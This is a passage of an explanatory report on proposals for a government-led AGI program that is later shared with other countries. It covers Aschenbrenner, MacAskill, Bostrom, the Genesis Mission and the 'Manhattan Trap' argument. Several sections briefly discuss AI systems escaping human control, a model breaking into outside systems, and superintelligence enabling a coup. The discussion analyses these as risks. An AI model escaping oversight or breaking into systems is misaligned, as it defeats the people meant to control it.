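# Building AGI as a national program and opening it to international ownership afterwards

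## What does it mean to build AGI nationally and share it afterwards?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people do. Private companies lead the work towards it, but since 2024 some writers and advisers in the United States have argued that the government will or should take charge of that work. One proposal for including other countries is that a single government builds AGI first and lets them join afterwards.

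In this approach, a government first starts a national program, meaning an AGI project that it directs, whether it owns the laboratories or works through contractors. When the program pulls ahead of all others, that government becomes the leading state. It then makes other countries an offer, which could be anything from paid use of the systems to a vote on how they run. At the far end of that range is internationalization, which moves ownership and control from the leading state to a body of several states. No government had such a program in October 2026, so the discussion of AI here is analysis of proposals. The evidence on how such offers turn out comes from older American technologies such as the atomic bomb and GPS.

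### AGI, weights and the lead

If a government promises to share "once we have AGI", when it must share depends on how it defines AGI. The definition above follows Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, who adds that the AI must also do the work more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of expertise. He warns that this is much more demanding than what some people have in mind. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) describes AGI as technology that does complex knowledge work at or above the human level, which leaves out manual work. A government could meet that definition years before it met MacAskill's. MacAskill's draft treaty would, if necessary, have an expert committee decide when AGI has arrived.

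Much of what a national program would produce is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the system. A state's lead is the time a rival would need to match its current systems. That lead depends partly on keeping the weights secure, because a rival that needs two years of research to catch up needs far less time if it can steal them.

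### Four things a leading state could share

Access is permission to use the systems without any say in how they are built or run. Forethought proposes cheap, restricted access through an API, a service that takes requests over the internet and sends back the model's answers. The weights stay on the project's machines, so the project can cut a customer off at any time.

Benefit sharing passes on revenue, products or services without ownership. For example, Nvidia and AMD reportedly won permission to export chips by agreeing to share revenue with the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The deal gives the government no ownership of either company.

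Equity is an ownership share that earns returns. The Commerce Department's $8.9 billion investment in Intel is an example. Equity may or may not carry votes, though people tend to assume that ownership includes them. In MacAskill's proposal, companies could buy shares in the AGI project and receive profits from them, but only countries could vote.

Control is the practical power to train, change, deploy or shut down the systems. The nearest familiar example is the "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which the US government made a condition of approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. A golden share gives its holder special governance rights, such as a veto over major corporate decisions, even without a large stake.

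A formal veto is still weaker than control in the sense meant here. A country could hold a third of the shares and votes in an AGI project, but the state hosting the data centers could ignore those votes. MacAskill therefore also wants physical measures, described below.

### Two American proposals from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, popularized the idea of a government AGI project. In June 2024 he self-published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph (Fortune, 2025). In its section *The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he called this a description of what would happen more than a recommendation. He expected officials to conclude that no startup could protect its model weights from Chinese espionage, and that no chief executive should command what he considered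 a decisive weapon. He was mainly concerned with superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, which he expected soon after AGI.

Aschenbrenner wanted allies to join the project while it was still under way, and named Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries. His model was the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. The two leaders also agreed not to use the weapon against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent, which gave each some control over its use. Aschenbrenner wrote that a coalition would supply "helpful checks and balances", but he discussed this in only a few sentences and didn't propose a mechanism.

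He proposed a different offer for the rest of the world, including non-democracies. He modelled it on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology, and on the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and inspection agency. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and commit not to use it offensively against the countries that signed up. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on uses with military potential.

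In another part of the series, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner wrote that the deal for China and other adversaries would come "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". He thought they would accept because they would know they had lost. The size of the lead mattered to him because a two-year lead would let the coalition "cash in" some of the time on safety work, while a two-month lead would leave it no margin.

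This is an early, very bare form of the build-first route, and it stops well short of international ownership. China would get benefits and a promise of noninterference, but no equity and no vote, and the weights would stay where they were. Aschenbrenner spoke of a broad coalition, but one "under a US-led umbrella".

Five months later the idea reached an official document. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, delivered its annual report on 19 November 2024. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, which would surpass the sharpest human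 minds at every task. That is more demanding than MacAskill's definition on quality, though it covers only mental work. They asked for two specific measures:

- multiyear contracting authority, with funding, so that the executive branch could sign up leading AI, cloud and data center companies;
- a "DX" rating for items in the AI supply chain, a defense-procurement label that puts an order ahead of others in the queue.

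All 12 commissioners voted for the report, and they marked this recommendation as one of the ten most important of 32. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticized the case for it the same day, writing in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commissioners were calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, in remarks carried by ThePrint.

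The recommendation mentions other countries only as competitors. Its stated goal is American leadership in AGI, and it includes no plan for what happens after AGI is built. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers that a planning failure in its own right. She takes no position on whether the US government should run such a project, but argues that if it does, the project's leaders should plan the end-state from the beginning. They would need a nonviolent way to use a decisive advantage that preserves adversaries' sovereignty and does not provoke retaliation. She acknowledges that this may be impossible, in which case she thinks the project should put diplomacy ahead of winning.

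### Three forms of national program

A national program to build AGI could take several forms, not only the closed government laboratories that the term "Manhattan Project" brings to mind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that the United States might nationalize its AI developers, create its own project, or set up a public-private partnership. The first two would produce state-owned laboratories. Another possibility is defense contracting, which Aschenbrenner thought more likely. The form matters because it determines what the government owns and can therefore open to international ownership.

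With state-owned laboratories, the government holds the weights, the data centers and the income, so it can hand over any of the four things without asking shareholders. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a president might get similar control over companies without buying them out. The Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense, might also allow the government to direct so much computing power to its own project that nobody else could train a leading model. Whether the law goes that far without Congress or the courts is disputed. A government that directs companies this way still does not own them, so it could offer foreigners access fairly easily but would have difficulty offering equity.

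Under a defense-contractor model, the government pays firms to build what it orders, as it does with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and what it can share later depends on the rights it reserves in its contracts. Aschenbrenner expected the firms to develop civilian versions privately once the danger had passed, much as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to develop the 707 airliner. If that happened, much of the profit would belong to the firms, and the government would have to tax it or buy a share of it before it could share any with other countries.

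In a public-private partnership, government and companies contribute resources and share the risks and returns. Private investors would own part of the project, so foreign states could receive only the government's part unless the founding agreement reserved a share for them. Aschenbrenner's other suggestion, a joint venture between the cloud providers, the AI laboratories and the government, comes close to this.

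The labels are loose in practice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) classes the F-35 fighter program as a public-private partnership, though many people would call Lockheed Martin a contractor. The Commission's proposal also relies on contracts with private companies, despite its Manhattan Project language. The F-35 program is useful here mainly because it sorts allies into three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive, whether they may bid for subcontracts, and how early they get the aircraft.

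A national program need not be secret. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) responded to the Commission by proposing a public, civilian program modeled on Apollo. By their account, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US output a year, so the dispute is over the kind of program, not its size. They think AGI will resemble a general-purpose technology more than a wonder weapon, and that a secret military project would lose the public's trust and could set off the race with China that Washington should want to avoid. An open civilian program would presumably be easier to share with foreigners, since less of it would be classified. But Chessen and Martell's aims are domestic. They want AGI to reflect American values and broadly benefit Americans.

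### Projects that are international from the first day

Several proposals sound like the build-first route but differ from it in who would hold the weights and who would have a vote on the day AGI arrives.

MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is the most detailed of these. It is named after the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. He suggests nine founders, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and the other eight would have 15 percent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them.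 Forethought's overview of this work, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), says the aim is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the rest day to day. It also says that most of the work is unfinished and that Forethought does not plan to take it further.

To back up the votes, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centers. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds. MacAskill says these measures are meant to stop the United States from taking everything over once AGI exists. The project would put them in place before it had anything worth seizing. If a state instead builds AGI first and shares it afterwards, it already has the complete weights in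 its own data centers when it makes its offer, and it has to give up any control it grants to others.

This distinction is not exact. MacAskill's arrangements would be interim, and a final settlement would be due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner, so some of the hardest bargaining would still happen after AGI was built. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies, which would start with a pilot project and leave agreements with adversaries to the last phase. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. So even an allied project would build AGI first and share it with China later.

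Belfield also ranked private, national and allied projects on seven properties. He put the allied project first on five, including legitimacy and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. He put the national project first only on security. These rankings are one researcher's judgments. If he is right about feasibility, a national program may well come before an allied one, whether or not anyone has planned what to share.

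## Does any government have such a program today?

No government had announced an AGI program of this kind by early December 2026. Private companies still build the most capable systems. The US government buys their products, pays for scientific research that uses them and, since September, has had voluntary safety commitments from six large firms. It is far more involved than in 2024, when the Commission called for a Manhattan Project, but no American effort combines government direction with the aim of building AGI.

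On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An official who writes "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean any kind of AI, such as a model that helps to design microchips, and not AGI specifically.

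### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the American effort that most resembles a national program. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), that called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy leads the mission and runs the national laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project.

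The mission focuses on science. Tech Policy Press' *Trump executive order launches AI Genesis Mission* summarizes the order's plan to use federal scientific data to train foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department is connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities and datasets into one platform for this work. Officials want to double the productivity of American research within a decade. None of this requires a system that can do everything people can do.

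The projects are similarly specific. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the department announced 12 larger "Phase II" awards worth $159 million in October 2026, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital simulation of its fusion demonstration device. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for training models, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop a shared system for designing and running particle accelerators.

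The Genesis Mission's funding is also small by Manhattan Project standards. About 15 federal agencies have committed a total of more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar contributions, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Chessen and Martell estimate that a program taking the same share of US output as the Manhattan Project would cost roughly $120 billion a year today. The federal commitment would be about 4% of that even if the agencies spent it all in a single year.

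Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Senate appropriators instead suggested capping funding for Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million. Lawmakers had not settled the final figure by late November. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, told FedScoop that funding limits what the mission can do.

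About 70 organizations have joined the consortium that supports the Genesis Mission. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that the contributors include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The AI developers give the government only access to their models, much as an AGI project would if it sold a foreign government a subscription. Research teams typically own what they invent, and the government receives only rights to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

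Genesis is therefore a public-private partnership, one of the three forms a national program could take, but it would leave Washington with little to internationalize. Trump's order directs the president's science adviser to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration, according to a House Republican Policy Committee memo (2025). This could give foreign scientists a place in a project, but it would not give their governments a say in OpenAI's or Google's models.

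### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Washington's other moves concern how AI companies behave and how agencies use their products. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that provides for a 30-day government review of powerful models. He had put off signing an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The same month he told the military and intelligence agencies to speed up their adoption of AI by adapting "the best commercial and open-source technologies", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

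On 29 September Trump and the executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to four layers of oversight:

- technical controls that monitor what models can do and whether they break into outside systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
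- an independent board committee that receives the findings and sees that the company fixes problems.

The accord is voluntary. It creates no government auditor and sets no single testing method, so a company could pass its own auditor's test and fail another's. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. Even if every company complies, the government gains no power to order a model changed or shut down.

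Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said the force would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The force has 120 days to report, which would be early February 2027. The White House has not disclosed a budget.

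A decision to start a national program could plausibly come from the Force, because its members are senior. But its announced work is to consult and coordinate, and the bodies forming around it have similar jobs. A Justice Department task force announced in November will be the department's main contact with the Force, but its own work is law enforcement, including cases against foreign actors who misuse American AI. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

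### The debate over federal ownership

Government ownership would change the government's position more than any of these arrangements, and it became a mainstream subject in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies. In June, Trump said he wanted to discuss federal stakes with industry leaders, and that the stakes "could be given to the American public". OpenAI then proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to a Financial Times report discussed in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). That stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion.

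The journalist Spencer Ackerman went much further in November. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) called for the government to use the Defense Production Act to nationalize the companies and pay their owners nothing. Ackerman considers this a question of sovereignty, because a few executives control what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. He specified that owners would get nothing because some readers of an earlier column thought he was proposing a bailout. France, by contrast, paid owners very large sums when it nationalized industries in the 1980s. Ackerman's proposal faces a legal obstacle, since the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

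Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all of these ideas. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he treats equity stakes and profit-sharing deals as "soft" nationalization. He would address public concerns with broad taxes or general regulation instead. He mainly objects that officials would end up deciding which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and he thinks competition makes those choices better. This objection seems strong against a 50 percent stake but weaker against a 5 percent stake, which would give officials few votes. Even so, a government that owns part of OpenAI has a reason to favor it over its competitors.

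Mike Masnick's complaints in Techdirt apply even to a small stake. He asks how the money would reach the public and who would bear the loss if AI companies' valuations fell. He also suspects that the companies are paying to avoid political attacks, which would make the stake a poor basis for a public program.

For the build-first route, the most important question in this debate is who would get the money. Trump spoke of making the American public rich, and Sanders also wants the public to own the companies. A government that acquired shares on those terms would have promised the returns to its own voters before any foreign government asked for a portion. With a 5 percent stake, it would also have only 5 percent of any dividend to share.

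Congress looks more likely to regulate AI companies than to buy them. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, assessed the prospects for AI legislation after the November elections gave Democrats at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and he doubts a strong bill would get that many votes. He considers narrower measures more achievable, including better protection for model weights, tighter export controls on chips, and possibly kill switches and mandatory incident reports.

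He says China may already be stealing the weights of American models, which would give it more access to the leading models than the US government has. He offers no proof of theft, but the comparison shows how far the US government is from controlling the technology it would later share.

### What the United States already offers its allies

The United States does not need a national program to make offers to other countries, and it has already made several. The broadest is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Jacob Helberg, now an under secretary of state, was on the Commission when it called for a Manhattan Project. He signed the initiative's founding declaration in December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. The State Department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers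 that could use their position to pressure a country.

In November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA (2026), the declaration covers sensitive technology, including the materials, components and software that go into AI, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy and computer networks. The signatories pledge to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security.

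These promises cover the inputs to AI. A partner may gain a safer supply of chips, but it receives no share of the companies that train models on them and no vote on what those companies build. Of the eight countries MacAskill wanted alongside the United States in an international AGI project, only Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed the San Francisco Declaration.

The American AI Exports Program offers other countries something closer to access than ownership. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 to promote the use abroad of "full-stack" American AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). A full stack includes everything from chips and data centers to models and applications. A country that buys the package might own the buildings and hardware and could benefit a great deal from the services,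 but the model developer would still belong to its American shareholders.

In a separate arrangement for scientists, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science in October 2026, pledging to expand researchers' access to AI tools, data and computing. The endorsers listed in IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) include Germany and New Zealand, which did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, as well as Argentina, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Access for researchers is evidently easier to offer widely than a place in the supply chain, and the United States gives up no control by offering it.

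### China

China's government is more involved in its AI industry, but the leading Chinese models also come from companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The state supports that goal with investment funds and computing infrastructure, and regulators require security assessments of many chatbots and similar services before the public can use them. In August 2025 the government added its "AI Plus" policy, which pushes industries and public services to adopt AI quickly. It has announced no single project to build AGI. A secret one is possible, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing it from ordinary state support for companies.

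In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, to help countries develop and govern AI together. He said China would share its experience and products with other countries, especially poorer ones, but he did not offer them stakes in Chinese AI companies or votes over Chinese models.

Beijing presents this openness as a contrast with Washington's approach. Days before a Trump-Xi meeting with AI safety on the agenda, reporters asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about the San Francisco Declaration. She said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. Both governments are thus already competing to supply other countries with AI, while each keeps jurisdiction over its own AI companies.

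## Why build first and share later?

Neither Washington nor Beijing offers other countries control over its AI today, and someone who favors the build-first route would say that control should be shared only after AGI is built. Aschenbrenner comes closest to defending this view. The strongest case for it also relies on writers who prefer other plans, several of whom concede that partners would slow a project down and make it easier to spy on.

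### The case for one government going first

A single government can act faster than a group of governments. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that no international organization runs a leading AI project, and that negotiating a treaty to create one could take a long time. Belfield reviews the usual voting rules, from consensus to votes weighted by contribution, and finds that each risks either gridlock or the US being outvoted by its partners. MacAskill, in his Forethought note, lists bureaucracy among the drawbacks of an international project, and fears that it could make the project fall behind competitors or cause mistakes that let AI systems escape human control.

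One government can also guard the weights more easily. It can require citizenship and security clearances, have staff work in sealed rooms without their phones, and reject people with relatives abroad whom a foreign intelligence service could threaten. A private American employer generally isn't allowed to reject non-citizens unless the government requires it. Each partner country would add more people to vet. Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the Soviet Union's most important spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. But several other atomic spies were Americans, so excluding foreigners would not have kept the secret.

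Building first also gives a state more bargaining power. Before AGI exists, governments would be negotiating over shares in something that might never work. A state that already has it can show the others what they would gain by signing and lose by refusing. Aschenbrenner expected China to accept terms for this reason. Bostrom similarly imagines a lead so large that rivals see competition as futile and give up their own projects, although the leader he has in mind is a company whose shares foreigners can buy.

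Finally, a lead gives the builder time for safety work, which is why Aschenbrenner cared about its length. Bostrom thinks a frontrunner may need to pause at some critical level of capability so that its alignment team, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, can test safeguards. MacAskill believes that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The present lead would not allow a much longer pause, since Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

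The bargaining and time arguments conflict because a government can't use the same lead for both. If it used all seven months on safety work, it would have nothing left to bargain with, while keeping the lead for negotiations would mean building at full speed. Doing both would require a much longer lead than the United States has now.

### Partners before AGI

Belfield and MacAskill also want a long lead, but they think a coalition would have a longer one than the United States alone. American allies supply much of what a program needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the leading chips. Belfield adds talent from Britain and Canada and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. A coalition could also spread the cost, which he thinks could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, across several governments'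 borrowing.

In the proposed pilot project, a partnership of governments and companies would commit to buying the next generation of chips in advance and use them to train a leading model. It would build a larger computing cluster only if the pilot went well. After that it would absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by having chipmakers sell their best chips only to the partnership. The data centers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Washington would probably consult its partners but make the decisions itself.

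The allies in Belfield's proposal would therefore have less formal power than the founders in MacAskill's, who would vote on major decisions. The allies' influence would come from being able to complain or leave, which matters as long as the project needs what they supply. Belfield also expects adversaries to fear a joint project less, since a president could hardly plan a surprise attack in secret while relying on allies and companies to run the system.

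In his Forethought plan, MacAskill proposes that a small group of democracies other than the United States first form a coalition, which then negotiates with the United States and later invites other countries to join. Members could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, stop their citizens from working on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI. He admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that missing out could leave them powerless. Because the United States would still control most decisions under his plan, he thinks the threats would not need to be very credible.

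The best argument against waiting for an offer is that the allies have the most leverage while the leading state still needs their machines, researchers and money. After AGI, it would need the allies only to expand, and might soon be able to replace them.

MacAskill calls his preference tentative. He worries that the arrangement would be very unusual, that it might make worse decisions, and that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He also thinks American leaders are more likely to compare AI to electricity or the internet than to expect an intelligence explosion. In that case the allies would mainly be offering to share costs, which may not be enough to get them a veto.

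### Shareholders and competing companies

Bostrom would rather not have a national program. Under his open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI, and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. In his main example, a single publicly traded American company sells shares that carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, and citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy the others. China could invest too, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The US government would regulate the company and could block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalize it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

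Bostrom argues that international ownership from the start is fairer than national ownership, because an American program would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, 4.2 percent of the world's population, owned the whole project in equal parts, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. His rough estimate for world stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is also extremely unequal. The 0.96 figure assumes that the program never shares ownership with foreigners. It would fall if the United States later gave them a real stake, so the comparison counts against a national program only if one doubts that the sharing will happen.

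Bostrom trusts governments' long habit of protecting shareholders more than a new institution built for AGI. But he recognizes that an AGI company with enormous profits and few employees would be an obvious target for politicians, and Ackerman has already called for confiscation. Bostrom hopes that wealthy and powerful people in many countries would resist such demands if they owned shares. He also suggests keeping some data centers abroad and giving foreign governments a joint power to shut down the American ones.

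Owning shares would not guarantee foreigners access to AGI, because the US government could still ban the company from exporting its best systems. Bostrom accepts that for now the chance to invest would not persuade rivals to drop their own projects, but he thinks it might make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent.

OpenAI took a different position in a November 2026 statement. It wants many companies to succeed rather than a race with a sole winner, and it also treats competition between countries as legitimate. It proposes that developers agree on common standards based on two principles. The first is a limit, which could change over time, on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The second is that developers may pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which reflects how well a model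 predicts text, as the main measure, alongside other tests.

OpenAI supports this with its own experience. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls a real competitive cost, without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to similar standards. That is a good reason for common rules. But OpenAI has an obvious interest in a plan that leaves it independent, and it does not say who would enforce the standards, especially in China. Under this plan, no state would have a finished AGI program to internationalize. Countries without a leading company would still be customers, though they could choose between suppliers.

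### Limits first, or no sharing at all

Some researchers want to stop the race before anyone wins it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations by chips) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is low enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations to train. Since better algorithms could make small runs dangerous, the coalition would also restrict some research.

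This agreement would make a national AGI program illegal. Its designers list the drawbacks, including lost benefits, a risk of leaking secrets to inspectors, and the end of the American lead. They accept these because they think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They think an international project would not help because it would face the same unsolved technical problem. They do not think the United States should stop alone, since the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

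The agreement could last for decades, and somebody would have to decide when it ends. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organization works out the conditions for resuming. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed for a leading data center.

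A joint AGI project could follow such a period. Governments would then negotiate over ownership while none of them had AGI, so the leading state would lose its main advantage in the talks. But the state that expects to lead would have to give up that advantage at the start, in exchange for a project that may come decades later or never.

Other people would rather the leader kept everything. Belfield calls this maximalism, and thinks it might be possible only through a more expensive and difficult unilateral project. The main argument for it is that a state cannot take back model weights once it has handed them over, and each new holder is another target for thieves and another government that might remove the safeguards. This doesn't justify refusing other countries a share of the profits, which they cannot turn against the state that pays them in the same way.

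### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025) make the most direct attack on building first in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that anyone who holds the beliefs that lead people to want a race should conclude that racing is extremely dangerous. They focus on superintelligence because they think AGI alone might spread gradually through the economy without giving its first developer a decisive advantage. Their argument still applies to a national AGI program if it continues to superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner and MacAskill both expect.

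They argue that the case for a race depends on two assumptions. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which requires a sudden jump in capability and a way to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrent. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

The first risk is war. If superintelligence would put China at the mercy of the United States, then China has good reason to stop the American project before it is finished, even at some risk of war. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not try. China might not realize what is at stake, but then the United States would not need to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, which they think is unlikely given how large the data centers would be. Or China might expect to win, but then the race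 is close and neither country has time for safety work.

But an attack is not the only rational response. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that full American nuclear retaliation would threaten an attacker as much as American superintelligence would, so China would attack only if it thought it could keep the war limited. Part of their evidence that states would take this gamble is a war game in which states that fell behind regularly went to war, though the players did not risk real destruction.

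The political scientist James Fearon doubts the first assumption because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). If he is right, a rival has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear alone could start a war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge the other's strength and act too quickly in a crisis. They also think China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, but an American crash program might change that.

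A supporter of the build-first route can avoid this part of the trap by arguing that the United States might want a lead for economic reasons, or to gain time for safety work, without expecting military dominance. Katzke and Futerman allow for this by distinguishing general technological leadership from a race to superintelligence. But this more modest claim weakens the case for sharing later, because Aschenbrenner's offer works only on rivals who know they have lost. If the lead is not decisive, they may prefer to continue their own projects.

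Loss of control is the second danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is. They argue that a decisive advantage makes it worse, because a system that can defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. Such an advantage also makes loss of control more likely, because only very fast progress would produce it, and fast progress leaves little time to develop new safeguards. Supporters of building first reply that this is why the leader needs a large margin. That reply works only if the leader slows down, which will be hard for a government that believes its survival depends on being first.

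### Who controls the program at home

The third danger is that a few people would gain overwhelming power inside the winning country. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other states. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. Aschenbrenner hopes the American constitutional system would contain that power. Katzke and Futerman answer that the AI system might be too strong for any existing check, and that a race would force the government to build it quickly and without public debate.

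The Manhattan Project gives some support to their worry about secrecy. Only a few congressional leaders knew it existed, and Bostrom notes that Harry Truman, then vice president, was not told about it until Franklin Roosevelt died. This objection applies less to the open civilian program that Chessen and Martell propose, although a public budget and mission would not by themselves determine who can give the system orders.

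Private development also concentrates power, so that risk does not automatically count against a national program. Belfield considers companies less legitimate than governments for decisions that affect everyone, but he thinks a national project is the easiest of his three options to misuse. To reduce the risk of misuse, MacAskill proposes bringing in other democracies. In his Forethought note, he argues that each member would demand safeguards for fear of being dominated. He also argues that because would-be dictators are rare among democratic leaders, the typical member of a coalition is much less likely to be one than a single leader chosen at random.

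The most serious problem with sharing later may be that foreign partners miss the chance to insist on checks while the program is being designed. Partners who join after AGI will find somebody already in charge. If that person has taken control of the country, he or she will decide whether to keep the promise to share.

### Is it a race that nobody wants?

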